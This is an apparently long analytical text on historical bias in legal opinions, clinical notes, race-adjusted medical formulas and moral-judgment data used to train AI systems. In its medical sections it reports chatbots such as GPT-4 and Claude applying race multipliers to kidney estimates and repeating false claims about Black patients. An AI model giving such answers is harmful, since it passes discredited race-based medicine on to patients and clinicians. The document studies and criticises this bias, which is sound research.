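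Scaling up this way probably overstates the total. One opinion may be two steps away from dozens of slave cases, and multiplying by 55 counts it again for every group of 200 that leads to it. Simard had to remove 2,345 repeats from the one sample alone. Adding the slave cases, the direct citations and 55 times 19,798, with no allowance for overlap between groups, gives almost exactly the 18 percent. That figure is safer to treat as an upper estimate, although the search also missed cases that involved enslaved people but never used the word "slave". Simard adds that a passing mention counts the same as detailed reliance, and that the data include citations in which a court criticised the older case.

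Slave cases were not unusually influential for their time. A comparison sample of 200 cases of all kinds from before 1866 averaged 14 citations, though the difference from slave cases was not statistically significant. The cases in that sample from slave states averaged 6.8. Judges have evidently not avoided slave cases, which supports Simard's claim that the profession treats them as normal law. But the comparison sample led to even more cases at the second step, 27,794. The 18 percent is therefore due in large part to how densely American opinions cite one another, and the same calculation for any large group of old cases would give a high figure.

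The slave cases in the sample date on average from 1843, the cases that cite them from 1891, and the cases that cite those in turn from 1917. An AI developer who deleted every opinion from before 1866 would keep the later opinions that repeat the slave cases' rules but lose the documents that show where those rules came from.

### Courts and people missing from the record

Legal corpora also omit a great deal of law. Native American nations have their own courts, but until 2025 the Bluebook had no dedicated system for citing tribal law, according to UNM School of Law's *New Edition of The Bluebook* (2026). WisBlawg's *New 22nd Edition of The Bluebook Adds Tribal Law Citation Rules* (2025) notes that the new edition lists all 574 federally recognised Tribal Nations. Citation rules do not add opinions to databases, though, and the system that Matthews and colleagues used includes opinions from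 fewer tribal courts than state and federal courts.

Their main corpus left out tribal courts, so a model trained on it would learn about Native Americans almost entirely from state and federal judges. Simard told NPR that courts still cite racist opinions in Native American law cases. Representation bias makes this historical bias worse, because the corpus includes those opinions but not the opinions of tribal judges, who might have described the same people differently.

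Enslaved people appear in the record mostly through the words of others. Bicoy, Maxwell and colleagues, members of Simard's team, compiled a dataset of slave cases from northern states. Just under half of the decisions, 139, name at least one enslaved person. The Connecticut case *Arabas v. Ivers* (1784) concerned a man called Jack, who had fought in the Continental Army. A man who claimed to own him had him jailed in New Haven. The court freed Jack because his enslaver had consented to his enlistment. The published decision is only a few lines long. An association test that represents groups by names would miss the enslaved people in more than half of the cases in the dataset.

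### Adapting association tests to legal prose

WEAT's usual word lists do not suit court opinions. Caliskan and colleagues used first names to represent groups, but an opinion typically gives a person's full name once and then uses the surname or a pronoun. In the Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, Gerald Bostock soon becomes "Mr. Bostock". Opinions also include the judges' full names and titles. Historically, women received 12.3 percent of appointments to the main federal courts, so a test that uses first names partly measures who the judges were.

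The psychologists' pleasant and unpleasant words also don't reflect how judges express approval, so Matthews and colleagues built a list of legal praise and criticism. They began with ten positive words, such as "correct" and "consistent", and ten negative ones, such as "mistaken" and "untenable". They added up the embeddings of the positive words, subtracted those of the negative words, and looked for other words whose embeddings pointed in the resulting direction. Reversing the subtraction gave them more negative words. They then checked the results by hand and removed "manly", "gentlemanly" and "Bachelor" from the positive list.

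Another pair of lists represented legal outcomes, one with forms of "grant", "accept", "affirm", "approve" and "sustain", and the other with forms of "deny", "decline", "vacate" and "overrule". The team considered bias in outcomes more dangerous than bias in sentiment because some legal software extracts outcomes from opinions to predict how a motion (a request for a ruling) will fare. If the software undercounted wins for one group, lawyers might advise clients from that group to settle cases they could have won.

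Matthews and colleagues represented racial groups with surnames from the 2010 census that had a more than 90 percent probability of belonging to one group. Because some surnames are also ordinary words or the names of places or companies, the team kept only capitalised forms and discarded the 20 percent of names whose embeddings were least similar to those of surnames in general.

The original WEAT lists already showed bias in the legal embedding. The effect size for European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words was 0.88, against 1.41 in the web text that Caliskan and colleagues had tested. For gender with career and family it was 1.75, against 1.81. The adapted lists gave a more complicated picture. In the table below, a positive effect size means that words for men lay closer to the favourable list:

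| Words for men and women | Pleasant or unpleasant | Legal praise or criticism | Grant or deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and common nouns | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Judges' first names | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| Caliskan and colleagues' first names | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.51 |

Tests of sentiment and outcome can give opposite results. In the tests using judges' names and ordinary gender words, women were closer to pleasant words, but men were closer to words for granting. An auditor who tested only sentiment might conclude that the embedding favoured women. The grant-or-deny result was also more consistent than the pleasantness score, which moved from −0.50 to 0.21 when Caliskan and colleagues' names replaced the judges' names. The team's error estimates for all these tests were no higher than 0.013 because they came from resampling words within each list and so did not cover the choice of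 list.

The contrast between sentiment and outcome was larger for race. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were much closer than European surnames to pleasant words, but also much closer to words of legal criticism. Hispanic surnames had a small disadvantage on pleasantness and a large one on both legal tests.

These results do not show that judges criticised the people concerned. The expanded positive list mostly contains words about character, such as "cheerful", "obedient" and "thrifty", while the negative list mostly contains words about arguments and rulings, such as "meritless", "inadmissible" and "untimely". A surname that appears mainly in opinions about procedure would therefore score badly even if no judge had criticised anyone with that name. The outcome lists are also ambiguous, because "affirmed" is good only for whoever won in the lower court, and "vacated" is good for a prisoner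 whose conviction has been vacated. Finding out who won would require counting outcomes case by case.

Averages over the whole corpus also hide differences between areas of law. Matthews and colleagues sorted the opinions into seven areas and retested gender bias using pronouns and common nouns. The grant-or-deny bias was significant in every area except criminal law. Strong bias in legal praise and criticism appeared only in criminal and property law. The career and family bias was large in all seven areas. A company building a tool for property lawyers should therefore test it on property cases.

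### Removing the older opinions

Matthews and colleagues tested whether leaving out the oldest texts would reduce this bias. They trained embeddings on collections that all ended in 2020 but began in different years. The earliest began in 1865, just after the Civil War, and the others began in 1896, 1930, 1954, 1968, 1980 and 2000.

African American and Hispanic surnames still had moderate to large disadvantages on both legal tests in every collection. As the team removed older opinions, the disadvantage on legal praise and criticism shrank slightly, while the grant-or-deny disadvantage stayed about the same. For Asian and Pacific Islander surnames, the grant-or-deny disadvantage was strongest in the collection from 2000 to 2020. The link between gender and career or family also persisted in every collection.

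The experiment is good evidence that developers cannot remove these associations with a date cut-off alone. It is much weaker evidence on whether judges have become fairer. All the collections include the same recent opinions, which dilutes differences between periods. Opinions written after 2000 also quote and apply older ones, and they record present-day inequalities in who gets sued, prosecuted or deported. The experiment cannot separate these causes. The team also derived its words for legal praise and criticism from an embedding of the full corpus, so older opinions had some influence on the test of recent ones.

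Comparing separate periods is a better way to study change over time. Jinturkar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions*, using more than six million state and federal cases from 1860 to 2009. In nearly all regions and periods, traditionally Black names lay closer to unpleasant words and traditionally white names closer to pleasant ones. They found no evidence that bias was higher before 1950, or that it had changed more in the Northeast than in the South. This agrees with the date cut-off experiment, but it doesn't prove that there were no such differences. The test also used names and pleasant words, a combination that Matthews and colleagues consider unsuitable for legal prose. In addition, names typical of Black Americans today may hardly occur in opinions from the 1880s.

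Rice, Rhodes and Nteta, in *Racial bias in legal language* (2019), had already found the same association between names and pleasantness in appellate opinions, using a corpus about a tenth the size of Matthews and colleagues'. Three teams using different collections and partly different word lists agree on the direction of the racial bias. But their results are not fully independent, because all three studied American courts and their collections probably share many opinions.

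The evidence on gender is less consistent. Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, examined 6.7 million cases from the Caselaw Access Project. A standard list of employment words leaned towards men by only 0.03, less than half the standard deviation of 0.07 for common words in the embedding. Part of the same list leaned slightly towards women. Baker Gillis therefore built new lists from the 500 words whose frequency differed most between sentences about men and sentences about women. "Office" was the most male word, leaving aside pronouns and legal terms, and "husband" was the most female. With these lists, employment leaned towards men by 0.19 and family towards women by 0.22.

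The new lists gave much more consistent results, partly because of how the words were chosen. Words selected because they appear more often near male terms in a corpus will naturally lie closer to those terms in an embedding of that corpus. The method is useful for discovering which subjects separate men from women in legal writing, including some Baker Gillis had not thought to look for, such as sexual insults for women and violence for men. It is less useful as an independent test of whether a bias exists.

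Baker Gillis also tracked the employment bias in five-year periods over the last century. It fell as women entered the workforce and stayed close to zero after 1980, with a slight lean towards women. The bias correlated with the gap between men and women in the labour force (r² = 0.88), although any two quantities that decline steadily over the same century will correlate strongly.

This is compatible with the results of Matthews and colleagues, who still found a strong career and family bias in opinions from 2000 to 2020. Their test subtracts closeness to family words from closeness to career words, so it can give a high score even if men and women are equally close to career words. "Husband" remained the most distinctive word in sentences about women in every period up to 2017. American opinions may well have stopped associating work with men while continuing to discuss women largely as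 wives and mothers.

### Evidence from other countries

Research outside the United States has used different methods. In *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024) used a dataset of 85,274 Swiss cases in German, French and Italian. Instead of using embeddings, they tested whether certain words occurred unusually often in the description of the facts in cases that the court dismissed or approved. They started with a list of 70 English terms for groups of people, which experts had marked as "dispreferred", then translated and expanded the list.

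About 76 percent of the cases in the training data ended in dismissal. Of the 3,928 occurrences of the French word *victime*, 79.7 percent were in dismissed cases, a small but statistically significant difference. Of the 144 occurrences of the German word *Hausfrau* (housewife), 44 percent were in approved cases, compared with 24 percent overall. A model trained to predict judgments could learn to use such words as shortcuts.

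Some results look like artefacts of translation. The French word *intitulé*, apparently a translation of "entitled", means "titled", as of a document. Equivalent words also had different associations across languages. *Hausfrau* was associated with approval and its Italian counterpart *casalinga* with dismissal, while French *arabe* was associated with dismissal and German *Arabisch* with approval. Cases in the three languages may actually differ, but these results could also be due to chance. The team accepted any result with a p-value below 0.1, so about one harmless word in ten could appear biased in a given direction. They also split long cases into pieces and counted words in each piece, although the test assumes that the counts are independent.

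The subject of a case may explain some of the remaining patterns. Words for "disabled", "visually impaired" and "paralysed" were mostly associated with approval. These words probably appear often in benefits disputes, which may have a different success rate from criminal appeals. A fairer test would compare cases of the same type with and without each word.

American word lists also transfer poorly to other countries. *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (2023) took the race keywords from Matthews and colleagues and counted them in computer-generated summaries of Indian and British judgments. In the British data, some specialised legal models produced summaries with slightly more keywords for Black people than for white people. That result could reflect cases under the Race Relations Acts, which the study mentions, since a judgment that enforces a ban on discrimination has to name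 the group that suffered it.

### Ordinary meaning as evidence in court

Under textualism, now the dominant approach to interpreting statutes in US courts, judges apply the ordinary meaning a law's words had when the legislature passed it. Some look for that meaning by searching a corpus, a large collection of texts, to see how people used a word and which sense was most common. In 2021 Matthew Jennejohn, Samuel Nelson and Carolina Núñez reported gender bias in a corpus that judges use for this purpose.

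A word can cover things that people rarely used it to describe. Suppose nearly every "engineer" in an old corpus is a man because nearly all engineers were men. A judge who looks for the most common use might conclude that the word ordinarily meant a man, even though speakers at the time would also have called a woman with the same job an engineer. A textualist could reply that a historical corpus ought to reflect the usage of its time, sexist or not, because the legislature wrote the law in that language. The reply has some force, but even a corpus that accurately reflects its time can mislead a judge about what a word covered.

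In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" included the installation of an in-ground trampoline. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom suggested that judges consider asking language models such as ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of words. He argued that the models learn from everyday language, take context into account and are easy to use. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes two methods proposed by supporters of this idea. A judge could ask a model what share of the public would call a bicycle or a pushchair a "vehicle", or could measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of those words. The results of both methods correlated significantly with a survey of 2,800 English speakers.

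That survey is evidence in the models' favour, but it concerned vehicles, a subject on which historical bias has little effect, so it cannot show that a model would do equally well with "family", "head of household" or "dangerous person". If judges used cosine similarity as evidence, the kind of associations WEAT measures could directly affect how they interpret a law. Their opinions would then enter the legal record, where later models could learn from them.

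In a response to Newsom that Pruss and Allen cite, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert raise a more basic problem: too little is known about the models' training data to say whether it represents ordinary speech, and later training on people's ratings may move the models further from ordinary speech. A judge also cannot restrict a general language model to the years around a law's passage, as is possible when searching a corpus.

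Pruss and Allen argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, such as what harm a ban on vehicles in a park should prevent. In their view, even a model that perfectly predicted what most people would say would have no democratic authority to settle that judgment, so better training data would not meet their objection.

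## Bias in medical records, formulas and clinical language models

Medical text carries historical bias in how clinicians describe patients and in formulas that required different treatment by race. A note that calls someone "noncompliant" passes on one clinician's judgment of that person, but a race adjustment in a formula changes the result for every Black patient, regardless of how staff describe them.

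### How clinicians describe patients

Stigmatizing language is wording in a medical record that blames, doubts or stereotypes the patient. In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) searched for it in 48,651 admission notes from a large academic hospital in Massachusetts in 2018. They chose admission notes because other hospital staff often read them. Their word lists, drawn mostly from published guidance on diabetes and substance use and from studies of pain, included "noncompliant", "abuser" and "drug seeking".

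About 2.5 percent of the notes contained stigmatizing language. After adjustment for patient and author characteristics, notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain it than notes about white patients (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18). This difference is small in absolute terms but is about a quarter of the overall rate. The gap was wider among patients with diabetes (2.11 points) or substance use disorders (2.16 points), even after adjustment for illness severity. It was 1.00 point among patients with chronic pain, although only 37 notes in that group contained stigmatizing language.

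Notes about Asian patients were 1.16 points less likely than notes about white patients to contain stigmatizing language, and there was no clear difference for Hispanic patients. Knowing who wrote a note explained almost none of the variation, so a few prejudiced clinicians were not responsible for the overall result.

The 2.5 percent figure depends heavily on which language is counted as stigmatizing. The published word list includes "failure", which appeared 25,899 times, no doubt often in phrases like "heart failure". That many uses could hardly fit into the 1,197 notes the team counted as stigmatizing, so the figure must exclude many of them. Himmelstein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which language is stigmatizing.

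Other studies found larger differences. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies published by April 2022. In one, Sun and colleagues used software to judge words such as "agitated" and "refused" in context across 40,113 notes from an Illinois medical centre. Black patients had 2.54 times the adjusted odds of having at least one negative description in their records. In another, Beach and colleagues searched 9,521 outpatient notes for signs of disbelief, such as quotation marks around a patient's words or symptoms reported as hearsay. These signs were also more common in notes about Black patients.

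Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, studied 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals in the northeastern United States between 2017 and 2019. Some stigmatizing language appeared in the notes of 54.9 percent of Black patients and 46.7 percent of white patients, a difference of about eight percentage points. An odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages. The odds were 54.9 to 45.1, or 1.22, for Black patients and 46.7 to 53.3, or 0.88, for white patients, so the odds ratio was 1.39.

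Adjusting for age, marital status, insurance and preferred language reduced the odds ratio to 1.22 (1.09 to 1.37). Adding characteristics of the birth, such as whether it was a caesarean, reduced it to 1.16 (1.03 to 1.31). Some of the difference these adjustments removed may still reflect bias. The software counted descriptions such as "unmarried unemployed female" as stigmatizing, so adjusting for marital status removes part of what the study set out to measure. If clinicians write more harshly about patients with public insurance, that also disadvantages the Black patients among them.

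Black patients were also more likely than white patients to have *positive* language in their notes (adjusted odds ratio 1.18), particularly language that presented them as making their own decisions. Hulchafo and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be overcompensating for bias, but say there is no direct evidence of this in health care. Longer records would also give the software more chances to find both positive and stigmatizing language, but length of stay does not seem to explain the difference in stigmatizing language, because the odds ratio was similar for short and long stays.

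Almost half of the patients had stigmatizing language in their notes, compared with 2.5 percent of notes in the Massachusetts study. One reason is that each patient had about 11 notes, any of which could count. The definition was also much broader. For example, it included "Complained of itching on palms/soles" as portraying a difficult patient, though many clinicians would consider this a neutral report of a symptom. Because 45 percent of the data on race and ethnicity were missing, the team estimated them from names and addresses.

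Together, these studies are good evidence that American clinicians write more negatively about Black patients, because they found a difference in the same direction across several hospitals and methods. They don't establish how large the difference is, because each study used its own definition of negative language.

### Copied judgments and missing words

Electronic records let clinicians paste text from earlier notes, which saves time and keeps a patient's history together but also creates a lot of repetition. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) found that 50.1 percent of the text in one US health system's records duplicated earlier text about the same patient.

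Suppose a doctor writes "noncompliant with insulin" about a patient who could not afford it. If colleagues paste the sentence into their next four notes, the record seems to contain five observations of noncompliance, though only one doctor made that judgment. Correcting the original note leaves the other four unchanged. A model trains on the sentence five times unless the developer removes the duplicates.

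Stigmatizing language can also affect clinicians who read it. Himmelstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians read about a patient with sickle cell disease and chose less aggressive pain treatment when the description included stigmatizing language. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for software that would detect and replace such wording. It cites research in which home nursing visits averaged 46 minutes for patients with stigmatizing language in their notes and 70 minutes for others. This is only a correlation, and the patients may have differed in other ways.

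Bias can also lie in what clinicians leave out. A nurse who never asks about pain writes nothing about it, and a model trained on the record may treat the omission as an absence of pain. A search for stigmatizing words cannot detect such omissions. It might even make a neglected group's records look less biased, because shorter notes leave less room for those words.

In the birth notes, Hispanic and white patients had about the same adjusted odds of stigmatizing language, but only 7.1 percent of Hispanic patients had notes with signs of status or privilege, such as a partner's job at a prominent company, compared with 13.1 percent of white patients. *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes* (Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2024) found a comparable pattern in 12,905 outpatient notes from the southern United States. Notes about Hispanic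 patients contained fewer positive adjectives than notes about white patients, while notes about Black patients contained more negative adjectives and more words for fear and disgust.

Bilotta and colleagues used general-purpose emotion dictionaries, which fit medical prose poorly. The fear and disgust list included "abnormal" and "distress", which in a medical note may just describe a test result or a patient struggling to breathe. The analysis also adjusted for age but not for the severity of the diabetes, so some of the difference could reflect sicker patients.

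### A kidney formula with and without race

Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. Laboratories use the amount left in the blood to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well the kidneys are working. A formula published in 2009 by a research group called CKD-EPI used creatinine, age, sex and race. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

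$$\text{estimated GFR}=141\times\left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times0.993^{\text{age}}\times1.159\ \text{[if Black]}$$

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the creatinine term is (3.6/0.9)^−1.209, or 0.187, and the age term is 0.993^50, or 0.704. Multiplying 141 by both terms gives an estimate of 18.6. If the laboratory records the man as Black, it multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 21.5.

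In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20 or below. If GFR is estimated with a formula that adjusts for race, the same blood test result can qualify a patient recorded as white but not one recorded as Black. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (2024) describes a real patient of mixed parentage whose access to the transplant list depended on which race doctors assigned.

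The coefficient came from a pattern in the researchers' data, in which Black participants had, on average, better measured kidney function than others with the same creatinine. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle and so produce more creatinine, which *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* calls a racist presumption. Even if average muscle mass did differ, that would not tell a doctor how much muscle a particular patient has.

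In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race, and told laboratories to stop reporting results from formulas with a race coefficient. Critics of the coefficient had argued that race is a social category rather than a biological one, and that overestimating kidney function could delay diagnosis and treatment for Black patients. To make the new formula, researchers refitted the other numbers without using race, rather than just deleting the last term from the old one. For this man the result is 19.7 whatever his race.

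### Why the old formula persists

After a formula is changed, existing articles, textbooks and lecture notes still contain the old version. A 2015 paper that used the CKD-EPI formula followed standard practice, so its journal has no reason to retract it, and no equivalent of a legal citator marks it as outdated for a developer who downloads it. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* notes that medical teachers still present some race-based guidelines to clinicians, so new teaching material can also repeat old rules.

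A corpus may therefore contain many more documents that apply the race coefficient than reject it. Critics also usually restate the old formula before explaining what is wrong with it, as the judges in *Loving* quoted the marriage ban.

Tests of AI systems can preserve old formulas as well. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, checked the 55 medical calculators in the MedCalc-Bench Verified benchmark against current guidance. Sixteen raised some concern, and newer guidelines had replaced four. One of these was the MDRD kidney formula, which multiplies the result by 1.212 for Black patients. Because the benchmark takes each calculator's output as the correct answer, a model gets full marks for reproducing the race adjustment.

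Better arithmetic makes this problem worse. When the team gave a language model the formulas and the patient data and asked it to do the sums itself, it matched the benchmark on 36.5 percent of the cases for the four replaced calculators. When the same model wrote a short computer program to do the sums, the figure rose to 90 percent. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend giving any calculator the version and source of its formula explicitly. (Their review of the formulas was preliminary and the work of one person.)

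### Chatbots and race-based medicine

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested whether chatbots repeated discredited ideas. They asked ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, repeating each question five times because a chatbot's answers can vary. Two physicians assessed every response.

All four chatbots gave some race-based answers. Both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race to calculate estimated GFR, even when the question did not mention race. The justification in some of these answers was a false claim about Black people's muscle mass. For lung capacity, the chatbots gave race-based answers when asked about a Black man or woman, but not when the question left race out. All four also described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people.

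The chatbots did better on some notorious myths. All of them rejected the claim that white people have larger brains. GPT-4 correctly denied that Black and white patients have different pain thresholds, but some of Claude's answers claimed a biological difference. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have corrected answers on subjects widely known to attract misinformation. That would fit the results, since a rater is more likely to recognise a racist claim about brain size than an outdated number in a kidney formula. The developers did not publish enough about how they trained the models to confirm this explanation.

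The study collected only 45 answers per chatbot, so it shows that these errors occurred but gives only a rough idea of how often. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) put the same nine questions to Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2's answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race contained no inappropriate race-based content, but some of the earlier errors reappeared in other answers. The five reviewers also disagreed about what counted as bias, and no more than three of them flagged the same answer.

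A later test measured the size of the race adjustment. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients with random combinations of age, sex, creatinine and race, and asked three models to estimate each patient's GFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the CKD-EPI formula to the answers, which showed how much each model raised its estimate for Black patients:

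| Source of the estimates | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| CKD-EPI formula, 2009 | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's adjustment was almost identical to the old formula's, and Claude's was larger. Gemini made almost no adjustment, so models do not inevitably repeat the old rule. All three also estimated lung function differently by race. GPT-4, for example, put the lung capacity of Black women 0.162 litres below that of white women of the same age and height.

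GPT-4 and Claude were not simply calculating the formula. GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7, while the 2009 formula gave an average of 97.4 for the same invented patients. GPT-4 seems to have learned the race adjustment without reliably reproducing the rest of the calculation. This error is harder to notice than those in the 2023 study, because a doctor who asks only for an estimate sees a single number, while one who asks for the formula can see a race coefficient in the answer and reject it.

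Han and colleagues published in 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024, which their developers have since replaced. The most recent evidence also comes from older models that have been replaced. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) studied o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Across 36,000 short patient descriptions, both models frequently repeated racial and gender stereotypes about common diseases. Better reasoning does not by itself remove a stereotype, perhaps because a model can reason carefully from a mistaken idea of who gets a disease. These results are a reason to test current models, but they cannot show how those models behave.

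### Embeddings trained on medical text

Researchers audit medical embeddings for these patterns before a model gives an answer. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in ICU Notes Using Word-Embedding Neural Network Models* (2024), Cobert, Mills and colleagues trained word embeddings on intensive care notes from two hospitals. They measured the cosine similarity between descriptors such as "African-American" and groups of stigmatizing words, including words for violence and noncompliance.

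In notes written at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston between 2001 and 2012, descriptors for Black patients were closer to violent words than descriptors for white patients were. The reverse was true in notes written at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2022. Because both the place and the period differed, the comparison cannot show whether attitudes improved over time or the hospitals had different habits.

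It does show that an audit of one hospital's notes cannot replace an audit of another's. The choice of words also limits the result, because clinicians do not state a patient's race in every note. The test covers only the passages in which they thought race worth mentioning, and these may be unusual.

*Quantifying 60 Years of Gender Bias in Biomedical Research with Word Embeddings* (Rios, Joshi and Shin, 2020) compared word embeddings trained on biomedical articles from different decades. Traditional gender stereotypes had weakened, but many medical conditions, including some related to drug addiction and body dysmorphia, were as strongly associated with one gender as they had been 60 years earlier.

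The words a contextual model predicts can reveal its associations. *Hurtful Words* (2020), an audit of clinical language models, gives an example from SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers. The auditors had it complete a sentence about where a patient who became "belligerent and violent" was sent. SciBERT filled in "hospital" for a white patient and "prison" for a Black one. This association is plainly not medical knowledge, though a single sentence proves little about the model as a whole. The gender associations in the research articles are harder to interpret, because some conditions are more common in women or in men.

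### When a group difference is medically relevant

Removing every group difference from clinical text would remove useful information. Obstetricians need to know about a patient's cocaine use or lack of prenatal care, but the software Hulchafo and colleagues used classified a sentence about both as stigmatizing. Himmelstein and colleagues also concede that doctors may struggle to document care accurately without words such as "nonadherence". An auditor therefore has to separate what a note reports from its wording, since "declined" and "refused" can describe the same decision.

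The researchers also repeated the analysis with the neutral alternatives that the published guidelines recommend. These neutral words were not more common in notes about Black patients. They should have been if those notes contained more stigmatizing words only because they discussed drug use or missed treatment more often. This suggests that the wording itself differed, but the hospital's data lacked information on income, so the analysis could not rule out differences linked to poverty.

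Auditors can check a model's associations between groups and diseases against statistics on who has each disease. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* (2024) reports that an earlier study found GPT-4 exaggerated how common prostate cancer, hypertension and HIV were among Black patients, but came close to the real figure for colon cancer. The 2024 paper's own comparison of three chatbots found no consistent overrepresentation of Black or Hispanic patients. A model that matches the statistics may still be biased, because they count only diagnosed cases.

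An accurate statistic about a group also does not settle how to treat a particular person. Knowing that a disease is more common in one population may help a doctor decide which tests to order, but it is harmful if the doctor then fails to consider the disease in anyone else. The same association can therefore be acceptable in a textbook's discussion of risk but dangerous in software that ranks possible diagnoses.

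Formulas are a harder case because removing race can also do harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports warnings that dropping a strong predictor might unintentionally worsen disparities. In the kidney example, the new formula lowers the man's estimate from 21.5 to 19.7 if he is Black but raises it from 18.6 to 19.7 if he is not. A white patient just below the transplant threshold under the old formula could therefore end up just above it.

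The benefit also depends on the decision, as lung function tests show. Doctors compare a patient's lung capacity with a predicted normal value, which older equations set lower for Black people. Suppose the normal value is 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height. A Black man with a capacity of 3.1 litres has 89 percent of the lower value but only 78 percent of the higher one. A doctor using the race-specific value and a cutoff of 80 percent would consider his lungs normal.

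In 2023 the main European and American respiratory societies endorsed equations that average across groups instead. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites estimates that this change helps doctors recognise lung disease earlier in Black patients, and evidence that it may improve those patients' access to transplants. But a lower score could count against a Black patient who needs an operation that surgeons offer only to people with sufficiently healthy lungs.

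When race is a proxy for something else, the best solution is usually to measure that thing directly. Laboratories can estimate kidney function from cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle mass than creatinine does. If muscle mass is the concern, using cystatin C addresses it for both a muscular white patient and a frail Black patient, which no race coefficient could do.

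## Bias in moral judgment data and in the written rules given to AI

Court opinions and medical notes contain incidental moral judgments. AI researchers have also collected moral judgments deliberately, by measuring them in ordinary text or paying people to make them. Developers also write rules for how a system should behave. All of this material can carry historical bias, depending on whose judgments go into it.

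### Scoring actions by similarity

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, extended the idea behind WEAT from words to sentences. Their program puts an action into a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and compares the question's embedding with the embeddings of two opposite answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The score is the difference between the two cosine similarities:

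$$\text{score}=\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{a}_{\text{yes}})-\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{a}_{\text{no}})$$

If the cosines were 0.55 and 0.60, the score would be −0.05, which counts against the action. "Is it okay to" and "Is it polite to" can have different answers when asked about the same action, so the team averaged the scores from ten such questions.

Some results look like moral knowledge. "Kill time" scored 0.009 and "kill people" −0.047. Across 100 verbs, the scores also correlated at 0.73 with a WEAT-style measure of how pleasant each verb was. However, the team had picked the 50 most pleasant and 50 most unpleasant verbs, and leaving out the verbs in between tends to inflate a correlation.

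The program may be measuring pleasant wording more than right and wrong. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019. "Eat animal products" scored lower than "kill people". "Torture prisoners" scored slightly positive, at 0.003, although "torture people" ranked lowest of the five phrases about torture. Historical bias may explain this, since a lot of text reports the torture of prisoners as something that institutions simply did. Outsiders cannot check this because the encoder's original training text is not public. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) argued in *BERT has a Moral Compass* that a newer language model gave more accurate results, but a model that captures a text's values more accurately would also capture its prejudices.

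To compare periods and sources, the team retrained the encoder on several corpora: news reports, digitised books from the British Library, and a mixture of four religious works and the constitutions of 193 countries. They then ranked the same actions for each corpus. In the table below, 1 is the most acceptable action, and the ranks run to at least 125:

| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Religious works and constitutions |
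|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 94 | 19 | 27 | 11 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 123 | 115 | 125 | 96 |
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 107 | 123 | 84 | 67 |

Some of the ranks are plausible, such as the high place of churchgoing in the religious and constitutional corpus, but others are not. Divorce ranked far higher in books from the 1700s, when a full divorce in England required an act of Parliament, than in news from 2008 and 2009. Schramowski and colleagues write that every corpus shows killing people as extremely negative, but killing people ranked only 67th in the religious and constitutional corpus, where "be moral" was among the five lowest actions.

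A phrase's rank may also depend little on the corpus. The verb "divorce" does not occur in the 1987 news, yet "divorce my wife" ranked 123rd, presumably because of the modern web text the encoder had learned from before the team retrained it. The experiment is good evidence that the scores change with the training text, but a poor guide to what people in 1750 thought. It also combines scripture with constitutions, so its results can't be used to compare religion with law.

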